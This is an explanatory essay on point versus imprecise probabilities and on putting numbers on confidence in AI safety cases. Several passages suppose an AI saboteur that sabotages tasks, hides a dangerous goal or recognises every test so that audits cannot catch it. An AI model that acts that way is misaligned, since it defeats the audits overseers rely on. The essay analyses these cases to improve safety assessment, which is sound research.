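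### Weak audits of AI models

With a fixed prior, an uninformative audit doesn't lower the probability of danger. If a saboteur and an honest model are equally likely to pass, a clean result leaves Reviewer A's prior of 10% unchanged. A clean result is less reassuring when the audit is weaker. After the 300 clean tests, Reviewer B, who doubted the tests, put the probability of sabotage at 5.5%, while A put it at 0.5%. The satellite table shows the same effect for an estimated miss distance of 50 m, where increasing the error from 10 m to 100 m raises the probability of a collision.

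Dilution is a problem when an audit raises an alarm. Suppose the prior probability of sabotage is 0.1% and the developer will delay release if it exceeds 1%. An alarm from a strong audit, which flags 99% of saboteurs and 1% of honest models, would raise the probability to 9%. An alarm from a weak audit, which flags 60% of saboteurs and 40% of honest models, would raise it only to 0.15%. No result of the weak audit could delay the release, just as no tracking result could trigger a manoeuvre when the error was 1,000 m. A reviewer can check for this before the audit by asking whether its worst possible result would change the decision.

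The prior can also make danger look unlikely for no good reason. If an auditor lists 1,000 possible goals for a model, considers one of them dangerous and weights them all equally, the prior probability of danger is 0.1% only because of the length of the list. This prior resembles the uniform prior over satellite positions, and a weak audit would do little to correct it.

The validity criterion does not require a prior, but it is very strict. A saboteur that acts on at least 1% of tasks, whether or not it is being tested, has at most a 0.049 probability of passing 300 tests. After a clean result, an auditor can therefore assign a belief of 0.95 to the claim that the model is not a saboteur of this kind. But a saboteur that recognises every test always passes. If such a saboteur is possible, the criterion allows no belief in the broader claim that the model is not a saboteur of any kind, even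 if the auditor thinks perfect recognition is unlikely.

To support the broader claim, the auditor would need a minimum detection rate that holds for every kind of saboteur. A rate of 70% would allow a belief of up to 0.7 after a clean audit. Anthropic's automated audit reached that rate on a much weaker model, but that result doesn't establish the same rate for a stronger model that is trying to hide.

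## Arguments for and against giving up point probabilities

The false confidence theorem concerns how a statistical method performs over many possible datasets. Philosophers who want to give up point probabilities usually start from a single body of evidence and ask what credence it justifies. They argue that a person's credence should fit the evidence, and that some evidence is too thin or too vague to favour one number over its neighbours. They conclude that anyone who settles on one number in such a case claims more than the evidence supports.

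*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) illustrates this argument before rejecting it. Someone who has tossed a biased coin thousands of times and seen 83% heads should be about 83% confident of heads on the next toss. But suppose a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag. One could assign a probability of 18%, 54% or 91% to the next object being toothpaste, but none of these is easy to justify. Giving a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest.

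Choosing a point probability can be easy even when evidence is thin. Hardly anyone has evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet 50% is clearly about right, because nothing distinguishes the two answers. The bag example and the claim that a model is hiding a dangerous goal both lack this symmetry.

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise credences, thinks a range is the proper response to unspecific evidence, however good the assessor is at putting numbers on beliefs. Levi wrote that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" even after cool reflection, and Walley considered lack of information the most important source of imprecision.

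Both premises have critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports a precise credence, and that people may fail to reach it only because their powers of calculation are limited. Others follow William James and hold that people may believe whatever is consistent with their evidence, so a credence can go beyond the evidence without being irrational. Elga adds that requiring everyone to have a precise credence doesn't mean requiring the same one. Reviewer A's 0.5% and Reviewer B's 5.5% could then both be rational responses to the same 300 clean tests. This is a coherent way to keep point probabilities, but it means the number in a safety report depends partly on who wrote it.

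A precise Bayesian, who thinks that rational credences are always point probabilities, might look for a neutral number instead. The philosopher Chandler argues that no single distribution can be neutral about a quantity under every reasonable description of it. Suppose an auditor knows only that a model sabotages between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 of its tasks. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the probability that the rate is above 1 in 100 is

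(0.1 − 0.01) / (0.1 − 0.001) ≈ 91%.

The auditor could also describe the model by the average number of tasks per act of sabotage, which is between 10 and 1,000. If every number in that range is equally likely, the probability that it is below 100 is

(100 − 10) / (1,000 − 10) ≈ 9%.

These are two probabilities for the same claim. Using the set of all distributions over the range avoids choosing between them, but leads to belief inertia.

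### The weight of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes observed in 1921 that new evidence can raise or lower a probability but always adds "weight". Suppose one coin has landed heads on 50 of 100 tosses, and nobody has tossed a second coin, which may be biased. A precise Bayesian with a uniform prior over each coin's bias gives heads a probability of 1/2 for both. Joyce argues that these two states of belief are different and that a credal set can represent the difference, with a range close to 1/2 for the first coin and perhaps 0 to 1 for the second.

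Bayesians reply that the weight of evidence is reflected in how much new evidence would change a credence, an idea the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Hannes Leitgeb have developed. If the next toss of the untested coin lands heads, the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. For the tested coin, it rises only to 52/103, or about 0.505. A credence that new evidence hardly changes is called resilient.

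A developer could report resilience alongside a point probability, for example "3%, but 15% if the model turns out to recognise our tests". METR asked for something similar when it wanted Anthropic to specify which evidence would change its conclusion. Reporting resilience seems a good answer to the complaint that point probabilities cannot represent the weight of evidence. It doesn't answer the complaint that the evidence doesn't determine a single number, because how far the probability would move also depends on the prior.

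Resilience also gives no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin, because both bets have the same expected value. Many people would still prefer it, and defenders of imprecision think this preference can be rational. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain similar preferences without imprecision, by suggesting that people suspect anyone who offers them a bet of knowing something they don't.

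The width of a range does not reliably measure the weight of evidence either, though Walley tentatively suggested using it that way. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, their testimony adds evidence, but the range may stay wide. The 50% credence about births in 1984 is precise because of symmetry, even though almost no evidence supports it. A safety report therefore needs a separate assessment of its evidence, as Aven recommends, whichever format it uses.

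### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga objects that there is no acceptable account of how someone with imprecise credences should act. He imagines offering a person two bets, one straight after the other, on a claim H such as "it will rain tomorrow":

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, and learns nothing about H in between. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5. For someone with a credence of p in H, the expected gains are

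Bet A: 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p,

Bet B: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10.

Suppose Bet A wins $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet A is worth taking if the claim's probability is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so anyone with a point probability will accept at least one of them. But if a person's credence ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected gain ranges from −$5 to $12.50 for Bet A and from −$7.50 to $10 for Bet B. Many rules for acting on a range, including those of Levi and Walley, allow the person to refuse each bet. Someone who follows these rules can therefore end up with nothing, even though accepting both bets would guarantee $5.

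Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. The person could act on the midpoint of the range, 45%, but would then have to value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is as hard to justify as a credence of exactly 45%. Refusing Bet A could narrow the person's range to 60% or more, making Bet B attractive. But refusing a bet is no more evidence for H than deciding to wear a raincoat is evidence of rain. Or the person could refuse Bet A and plan to accept Bet B. Elga replies that Bet B has the same consequences whether or not the person has already refused Bet A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to let the earlier refusal affect the decision.

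Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that one rule for imprecise credences does forbid refusing both bets. Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Chandler also shows that at least one imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and argues that Elga has not justified the stronger one. Bradley and Katie Steele, however, find that the rule that forbids refusing both bets gives counterintuitive results in other problems. They defend rules that permit refusing both, and add that Elga's argument would also prove that any two goods are comparable in value, which seems too strong.

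The bets are a weak reason not to publish a range. They show a drawback of imprecision, because an organisation that takes decisions one at a time can miss a certain gain. But an organisation that knows both offers are coming can often commit to both at the start, and the pair is worth $5 under every probability in its range.

### When evidence widens a range

The earlier case of the coin, the boxer and the wrestler shows dilation, in which new evidence widens a range of probabilities. Statisticians including Walley, Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied dilation in the early 1990s, and the philosopher Roger White made it a prominent objection to imprecise credences in 2010.

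White's example has the same structure, but replaces the fight with a claim X that you know nothing about. Somebody paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then writes the true statement out of "X" and "not X" on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. Whichever statement lands face up, your credence in heads widens from 1/2 to a range from 0 to 1.

An audit could produce the same effect. Suppose auditors plant sabotage in half of a batch of programs and pick one program at random, so the probability that it contains sabotage is exactly 1/2. They run a new detector that gives the right answer with probability r, whether or not the program contains sabotage, but they know nothing about r. If the detector flags the program, the probability of sabotage becomes

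0.5r / (0.5r + 0.5(1 − r)) = r,

which could be anything from 0 to 1. If it clears the program, the probability is 1 − r, which could also be anything.

White finds it strange for such uninformative evidence to change a credence at all. He also appeals to the reflection principle, which holds that people's present credences should match the credences they expect to have later. If the auditors know that either answer will leave them with a range of 0 to 1, they should apparently have that range already.

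This also creates a practical problem. Suppose the auditors judge bets by the worst expected result in their range. Before running the detector, they would pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the program contains sabotage. Afterwards they would refuse the same offer, whatever the detector reported. By their original standards, they would therefore do better not to run it. In ordinary probability theory, by contrast, a result of the statistician I. J. Good implies roughly that free information has positive expected value.

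Defenders reply that the detector's answer is irrelevant only if r is exactly 1/2. For any other value, a flag is evidence for or against sabotage, but the auditors don't know which. Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler also try to resolve the worry about irrelevant evidence. Joyce answers the appeal to reflection by treating the credal set as a committee. The member who thinks r is 0.9 will move to 0.9 after a flag and to 0.1 after an all-clear. The two answers are equally likely, so that member's expected future credence is still 0.5. Every other member satisfies the reflection principle in the same way. The range is 0 to 1 after either answer, but the members' credences within it depend on which answer the detector gave.

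Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that, under a much broader class of theories, rational people can lose opinions as they gather evidence, so this is not peculiar to credal sets. These replies make dilation easier to understand but don't remove its practical drawback. A precise Bayesian whose prior for r is symmetric around 1/2 would ignore the detector and stay at 1/2, which is probably what most auditors would do.

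Testing the detector would be better still. If trials showed that r is between 0.6 and 0.9, a flag would give a range of 0.6 to 0.9 and an all-clear would give 0.1 to 0.4. Both ranges are less precise than the original 1/2 but more useful for deciding whether to inspect the program.

### Rewarding an honest range

A forecaster who gives point probabilities can be rewarded for honesty with a scoring rule. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports q pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Someone whose credence is p expects a penalty of

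p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q = p. A rule is strictly proper if an honest report always has the best expected score and every other report does worse.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011; journal version 2012) that no real-valued scoring rule for probability ranges is strictly proper. Suppose a rule extends the Brier score to ranges and gives a report of "30% to 70%" the same penalty whether or not the event happens. A report of 50% receives a penalty of 0.25 either way. If the penalty for the range is higher than that, a forecaster whose credence is the range does better to report 50%. If it is exactly 0.25, that forecaster has no reason to prefer the honest report. If it is lower, a forecaster whose credence is exactly 50% has a reason to report the range instead.

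Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, set out the main conditions behind the impossibility:

- The score depends only on the forecaster's belief and on whether the claim is true.
- Similar beliefs get similar scores.
- The score is a single real number.
- Rational forecasters regard their own belief as the only rational one, judging by accuracy alone.

Joyce would relax the third condition. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reject the fourth, which requires someone who is 90% sure of rain to consider a neighbour who is 90.1% sure irrational. They would require only that forecasters consider their own belief one of the rational ones. Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew instead see the theorem as another reason to reject imprecise credences.

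In a later paper, *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) confirm that no fixed score works if the forecaster knows nothing about how the decision-maker will use the range. They solve this by having the decision-maker choose randomly among ways of averaging the range, after telling the forecaster the odds of each. Suppose a forecaster reports a 60% to 80% chance of rain. The decision-maker draws a random weight, uses it to average the two ends, acts on the result and pays the forecaster a share of the proceeds. The forecaster uses the same weights to judge the possible payments. Misstating either end would lead to a worse action for some weights, so the honest range has the best expected payment.

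This works only if different probabilities lead to different actions. A choice between releasing a model and delaying it would not be enough, because many ranges would lead to the same choice and the same payment.

In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) keep the ordinary scoring rules and ask which point forecasts a person would find acceptable. If a forecast is acceptable whenever it has the best expected score under at least one distribution in the person's set, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the probabilities in the set. But a person who chooses the forecast with the best worst-case expected score gives only one number. Under the Brier score, that number is 50% if the range includes 50%, and otherwise the end of the range closest to 50%. A person with the range of 0.5% to 5.5% for sabotage would therefore forecast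 5.5%.

Asking for buying and selling prices has a different weakness. Schervish and colleagues note that a forecaster who must trade with an expert can avoid any loss by offering to buy at 0 and sell at 1. That range of 0 to 1 reflects the expert's knowledge and may have little to do with the forecaster's own uncertainty.

### Rounded forecasts in a tournament

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence about the value of precise numbers. It analysed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament asked 380 yes-or-no questions on topics including who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

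Friedman and colleagues took forecasts given as percentages, divided the probability scale into equal bins, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. Dividing the scale into three bins corresponds to stating low, moderate or high confidence, and dividing it into two corresponds to using phrases such as "we judge", which convey only that something is likely. The table shows how much this rounding increased Brier penalties on average.

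| Number of bins | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Three | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| Two | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |

The superforecasters, whom the organisers chose from the top 2% each year, lost the most. Much of their average loss came from a few questions, but even their median penalty rose by 55% with three bins.

The results for low probabilities are the most relevant to safety claims, and they are mixed. When Friedman and colleagues used seven bins, every forecast from 0 to 14% was rounded to about 7%. Across all forecasters, this raised the average Brier penalty by 3.4% but slightly lowered the median. Under a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more severely, it lowered both. For superforecasters, however, it raised the median Brier penalty by 32%. Fine distinctions between low probabilities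 were therefore useful when skilled forecasters made them, and anyone making them in a safety report would need to demonstrate similar skill.

The questions also differed from most safety claims. They all had answers that judges could record, and people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. None was about a present fact, such as whether a model already has a hidden goal. Friedman and colleagues expect people to find questions about present facts easier than forecasts, but have no data to confirm this. Their findings would apply better to a question such as "Will this developer disclose another intrusion within 90 days?"

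The study also did not test ranges that forecasters chose themselves. Replacing a bin with its midpoint assumes that the two mean the same thing, which defenders of credal sets deny. The study is good evidence for using numbers instead of phrases such as "very low", but it provides little evidence on whether those numbers should be points or ranges.

### Forecasts of extinction from AI

The dispute over point probabilities is sharpest for forecasts of human extinction, which nobody can ever score. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on such forecasts. No past events resemble extinction from AI closely enough for forecasters to estimate its risk the way insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from data on similar drivers. Forecasters also lack a model of technological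 progress and governance comparable to the physical model astronomers use to estimate the risk from asteroids, so they are left with subjective judgment.

Those judgments vary widely. In the forecasting tournament that Lohn also cites, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

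Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions does not show who is right about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know every event's true probability, one of whom never reports a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the forecaster without this limit had the better Brier score.

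That figure overstates the difficulty. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%. A direct check needs even fewer forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because if they were right, the chance of that result would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But this would show only that the forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events of that kind. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection still applies, because skill at forecasting such events may not extend to extinction from AI.

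They suspect that the logarithmic score also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster with a range of estimates should therefore choose one near the top. But some of this upward shift is justified. Even without any penalty, someone who finds 1 in a million and 1 in 100 equally plausible has an average credence of about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but 5,000 times the lower one.

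Reporting a range wouldn't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, since the ends would be as hard to justify as a single number. Their argument is about legitimacy as well as accuracy. They think a government that restricts the release of open AI models owes the people it burdens a better justification than a forecaster's guess. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so their argument doesn't rule out a developer using probabilities in its own release decisions.

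Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, is also cautious about such estimates but does not conclude that the risk is low. He discusses a model in which several layers of protection guard against an AI catastrophe. He argues that, because of how the layers are related, someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give catastrophe a higher probability than might first seem right. He also distinguishes risk from uncertainty, and argues that two kinds of uncertainty affect any estimate. Option uncertainty is usually doubt about what an action would lead to, and state-space uncertainty is doubt about whether the list of possible situations is complete. A credal set doesn't remove state-space uncertainty, because its distributions usually cover the same list.

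Some people would still ask for a best guess, because governments and developers have to decide something. Suppose an adviser's credence that a proposed pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe ranges from 40% to 70%. If forced to choose, the adviser might say 55%, but that doesn't show that the adviser's credence is 55%. It is also hard to show that acting on best guesses leads to better decisions in such cases, because nobody can calculate the expected results without first choosing some probabilities.

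A defender of best guesses can reply that even an adviser who suspends judgment must still recommend for or against the pause. Critics also often object that the ends of a range are arbitrary too, but the adviser can accept some arbitrariness and still object to adding more by choosing a single number within the range. If the pause is justified only when this probability is above 30%, the choice between a best guess and a range makes no difference, because the whole range supports the pause. If the threshold is 50%, the best guess supports the pause, but the range leaves the question open.

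## Confidence in safety cases, including those for AI models

The developer of a safety case usually splits its top claim into many subclaims, splits those again, and supports the lowest ones, the leaves, with evidence. A reviewer who doubts one of these smaller claims has to work out how much that matters for the top claim. Scoring methods assign a number to each leaf, combine the numbers under each subclaim into a number for that subclaim, and continue up to the top claim.

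In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) assess confidence in an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its subclaims are that the model would not make conventional attacks more effective, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in the top claim to confidence in a weather forecaster. If it turns out cloudy on 1 in 20 of the days when the forecaster predicts sun, the forecaster's method is right for 95% of those predictions, so a listener can be 95% confident in the next one.

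They chose Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound, then search for defeaters, which are reasons it might fail. They attach numbers only after dealing with the defeaters.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, explain how to get a number for a leaf. They separate what the evidence measured from what it is supposed to show. In the audit of 300 clean tasks, the measured claim is that the model sabotaged none of them, and the useful claim is that the model is not a saboteur. The step from one to the other may also have a side condition, for instance that the logs would have recorded any sabotage. Then

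confidence in the useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in the side condition.

Reviewer A gave the useful claim a probability of 99.5% after the clean tests, and Reviewer B gave it 94.5%. If both are 98% confident in the logs, their leaf confidences are about 97.5% and 92.6%.

Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to check that the evidence discriminates between the claim and its denial before using such a figure. For A, a clean result is about 20 times as probable from an honest model as from a saboteur, but for B it is only 1.9 times as probable. B's confidence of 0.926 therefore comes mostly from the 90% prior, which a reader couldn't tell from the two leaf confidences alone.

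### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

By 2016, researchers had proposed many ways to do these calculations. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve of them. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of variables with a probability table for each. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory (the theory of belief functions), Jøsang's opinions or a related approach, and one used a weighted average.

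The usual evidence for a method was a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Only two of the twelve methods came with any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway first reproduced the published examples where they could, to check that they understood each method, and then looked for a similar case in which the method gave an implausible result. They found such a case for nine of the twelve methods, including five of the six in the Dempster–Shafer group.

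In one kind of counterexample, a very weak subclaim among many strong ones barely changes the conclusion. Suppose a developer argues that a system is safe because it has dealt with each of ten hazards. Reviewers have strong evidence for nine of these subclaims, but most of the evidence on the tenth indicates that the hazard is still there. They record [0.95, 0, 0.05] for each of the nine and [0.05, 0.9, 0.05] for the tenth. With equal weights, averaging gives the top claim

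[0.86, 0.09, 0.05].

The system probably has an uncontrolled hazard, even though a belief of 0.86 looks reassuring. With 99 strong subclaims and one weak one, the belief would be 0.94. A developer could therefore raise the belief by adding easily controlled hazards to the list.

Multiplying the beliefs avoids this mistake, since 0.95⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.03. But multiplication also produces low values for good arguments. If all ten subclaims had a belief of 0.95, the product would be only 0.60, and it would keep falling as the developer analysed more hazards.

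A proponent can fairly say that one bad result doesn't make a method useless, because the method might still do better on average than a reviewer's unaided judgment. Graydon and Holloway accept that possibility but want controlled experiments or historical studies to show it. They also worry that a method's apparent rigour could lead decision-makers to trust a number without good reason.

Engineers who work on safety cases also seem sceptical. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 of them for *How Do Practitioners Gain Confidence in Assurance Cases?* and found that they preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. Interviews can't show whether the methods work, but these suggest that a developer that published a numerical confidence estimate would have to persuade a doubtful audience.

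### Seven parts of a cyber-misuse case

Barrett and colleagues applied two calculations from Assurance 2.0 to a small fragment of their cyber case. The first multiplies the confidences. The second subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1, where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. With leaf confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and further figures for the side conditions, multiplication gave a confidence of 0.2 in the top claim, and summing doubts gave 0.

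The calculations are easier to compare without the side conditions. Multiplying the confidences in the three leaves gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43. Adding the doubts gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the confidence is 0.3. The side conditions therefore cut the product by more than half, about as much as the three leaves did.

Barrett and colleagues describe both sets of results as applying to independent claims, but only multiplication needs independence. When doubts are summed, the argument fails if at least one claim is false, and the probability of that can't exceed the sum of the separate doubts, however the claims are related. Summing doubts therefore gives the Fréchet lower bound, the same kind of bound that applied to the audit and the monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby also identify it as the Fréchet bound and say that it applies to correlated claims.

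The matching upper bound is the smallest of the confidences. For the three leaves, the range is

[0.6 + 0.9 + 0.8 − 2, 0.6] = [0.3, 0.6].

Multiplication gives 0.43, which lies within this range but is correct only if the claims are independent. The range applies only to the probability that all three claims are true. The model might pose no unacceptable cyber risk even if one of them is false, so confidence in the top claim could be higher than 0.6. Similarly, when summing doubts gives a confidence of 0, the argument provides no guarantee, but the model could still be safe.

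Positive dependence between the claims helps the developer here, although it made the two barriers less safe. Suppose the fragment has seven parts and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the seven doubts are independent, the probability that every part is true is 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70. In the worst case, it is 1 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.65. But if the only doubt about each part is that the model may have recognised the tests, all seven parts fail together or not at all, and the probability is 0.95. A developer can therefore raise this probability substantially by showing that several doubts are the same doubt, though it then has to address that doubt.

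Without such an argument, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each of the fragment's seven parts to reach 95% confidence in its conclusion. Both methods give this figure because, when doubts are small, multiplying the confidences has almost the same effect as adding the doubts, so each part can have a doubt of about 0.05 / 7 ≈ 0.007. With 100 parts, the figure would be 99.95%. Barrett and colleagues think that such confidence would be very hard to achieve for leaves that depend on judgments about the future.

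They suggest two remedies. A developer could support one claim with several different arguments, so that the claim still has support if one of them fails. Or it could make a weaker claim that includes a probability, such as "the chance that misuse causes more than a stated amount of damage is at most 1%". Suppose a developer is 95% confident that a model poses no cyber risk, and 99% confident in the weaker claim. If we assume the worst whenever a claim is false, as in conservative Bayesian inference, the chance of disaster is at most 5% under the first claim and 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 ≈ 2% under the second, so the weaker claim gives the better guarantee.

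Barrett and colleagues conclude that putting numbers on confidence is difficult but that trying to do so can improve a safety case. Their results support the claim about difficulty more directly than the claim about improvement. The improvement is plausible, since a reviewer who has to put a number on every side condition will at least notice them all.

### Language models as assessors

Somebody has to supply the leaf confidences, and outsiders can't easily check a number that a developer's employee reached by private judgment. Barrett and colleagues propose getting the confidences from a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models. In the Delphi method, experts make estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates. Barrett and colleagues used their version to estimate the probabilities of particular defeaters in the cyber case, and regard it as reproducible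 and potentially more transparent than a human panel.

Reproducibility is an advantage, but a reproducible procedure can make the same mistake every time. Models trained on similar data may agree for the same bad reason, and five copies of one model are no more independent than five reviewers who read A's transcripts. In AI safety specifically, a model is also a questionable judge of whether a closely related model can hide its goals.

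Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI commentator thezvi, the review raised the concern that Anthropic knows what its alignment tests measure and may shape its models to do well on them. This criticism is useful even to readers who don't trust Claude, because they can check the reasoning. They can't check a bare probability from Claude in the same way. Language models may therefore be safer as a source of defeaters than of leaf confidences.

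In 2026, researchers also began to ask language models for a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. The same calculation works with ranges. Suppose a model gives the three cyber leaves ranges of [0.5, 0.7], [0.85, 0.95] and [0.7, 0.9], which contain the original figures. The smallest possible probability that all three are true is 0.5 + 0.85 + 0.7 − 2 = 0.05, and the largest is 0.7. Fairly modest uncertainty about each leaf widens the result from [0.3, 0.6] to [0.05, 0.7].

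It's hard to tell whether a language model's range reflects the evidence or a habit of wording. No real-valued scoring rule makes an honest range the uniquely best report, so training a model on a score would not guarantee that its range reflects the evidence. An auditor could test whether the range narrows when the model receives new, relevant evidence. The auditor could also repeat the old evidence in different words and check that the range stays the same, since a change would mean the model is counting the same evidence twice.

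### Matching the calculation to the argument

By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended multiplying confidences or summing doubts for general use. Both methods make confidence fall at every step up the argument and largely ignore the argument's structure. A developer who supports a claim in two different ways should become more confident in it, but these methods count the second line of support as another source of doubt.

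They trace the problem to the difference between logic and probability. In logic, every subclaim is a premise, and all the premises must be true. But an argument can have several subclaims for different reasons, and each reason requires a different probability calculation. Their new method therefore involves identifying which concerns each subclaim eliminates and how the subclaims overlap.

Suppose the parent claim is that a program has no dangerous fault. One subclaim about testing has a confidence of 0.9, and another about static analysis, which examines code without running it, has 0.8. Elementary probability gives these answers:

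| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Without assuming independence | With independence |
|---|---|---|
| Both must hold | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Either is enough | 0.9 to 1 | 0.98 |
| The first covers 70% of cases, the second the other 30% | 0.87 | 0.87 |

If both subclaims must hold, the old calculations are still appropriate, and Bloomfield and Rushby keep them for such steps. If either one is enough, the second subclaim can't lower the confidence below 0.9, but it may add nothing, for example if static analysis would find only faults that testing has already found. If the subclaims cover separate circumstances, such as different operating modes, the overall confidence is an average of the confidence in each subclaim, weighted by how often its circumstance arises, and whether the subclaims are independent doesn't matter.

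Values of 0.9 and 0.8 can thus combine to give anything from 0.7 to 1, depending on the structure of the argument. For an AI model, a developer might present behavioural tests and a study of the model's internals as separate ways to show that it has no dangerous goal. A reviewer should ask whether each would be enough on its own. If the study of internals can only confirm what the behavioural tests suggested, the first row describes the argument better than the second.

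All of this uses ordinary probability. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence in a claim as a subjective probability that it is true. They do without Dempster–Shafer theory because Assurance 2.0 requires reviewers to settle the logic and resolve the defeaters before they assign probabilities. In most other methods, reviewers check the logic only informally, so they rely heavily on the numbers to judge whether the argument is good. Under Assurance 2.0, the remaining doubt is smaller and concerns claims that reviewers already accept, and Bloomfield and Rushby think that simple probabilities can express it. Dempster–Shafer theory can assign mass to ignorance, but this is most useful when a case has large gaps, and under Assurance 2.0 reviewers should address those gaps before they quantify confidence.

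Their answer to Graydon and Holloway also relies on this. In the example with ten hazards, reviewers would reject the argument at the logical stage, before anyone calculated 0.86, because it includes a subclaim they don't believe. That seems right, but it relies on the logical stage to exclude the counterexample. If the ten hazards arose in separate and equally common circumstances, the third row of the table would again give 0.86, which would at least have a clear meaning, that the developer's claim probably holds in a circumstance picked at random. Reviewers would still need to decide how weak a subclaim can be before they reject the whole argument. Graydon and Holloway's request for experiments or historical studies also stands, because a mathematically sound method can still give poor results when people put poor numbers into it.

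Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers to compare costs with confidence and to see how doubt is spread across an argument, but not as the main test of a safety case. They give historical examples of problems with both verbal and numerical estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious but unquantified concerns about seals in cold weather.

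### Opinions about machine-learning components

Two papers from 2026 instead keep ignorance separate. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* both use Jøsang's opinions, which consist of belief, disbelief, uncertainty and a base rate. Both are meant for systems with machine-learning components, where developers often have a lot of test data but can't explain exactly why a component works.

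The three cyber leaves show what a separate number for ignorance adds. Suppose the leaf at 0.6 is weak because nobody has tested it thoroughly. Its triplet is then [0.6, 0, 0.4], and the other two are [0.9, 0, 0.1] and [0.8, 0, 0.2]. If the claims are independent and must all hold, a simple rule multiplies their beliefs to get the belief in the conclusion. The disbelief is the chance that at least one claim fails, based on the evidence against each, and the remainder is ignorance. The result is [0.43, 0, 0.57]. If instead 40% of the evidence on the weak leaf counts against it, its triplet is [0.6, 0.4, 0] and the result is [0.43, 0.4, 0.17].

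The belief is the same in both cases, but the developer should respond differently. More testing might be enough in the first case, while in the second the developer probably has to change the system. Reviewers using Assurance 2.0 would also discover the difference, because they would treat the evidence against the leaf as a defeater, but the final probability wouldn't reflect it.

Opinions are also easy to update while a system is running. Suppose an object detector in a car gets all 98 of its test images right. With Jøsang's usual prior weight of 2, the opinion that it will get the next image right is [0.98, 0, 0.02]. It then makes ten mistakes in 100 images from real roads. The totals are now 188 right and 10 wrong, so the opinion becomes [0.94, 0.05, 0.01]. Disbelief has risen because of the mistakes, and ignorance has fallen because there is more evidence.

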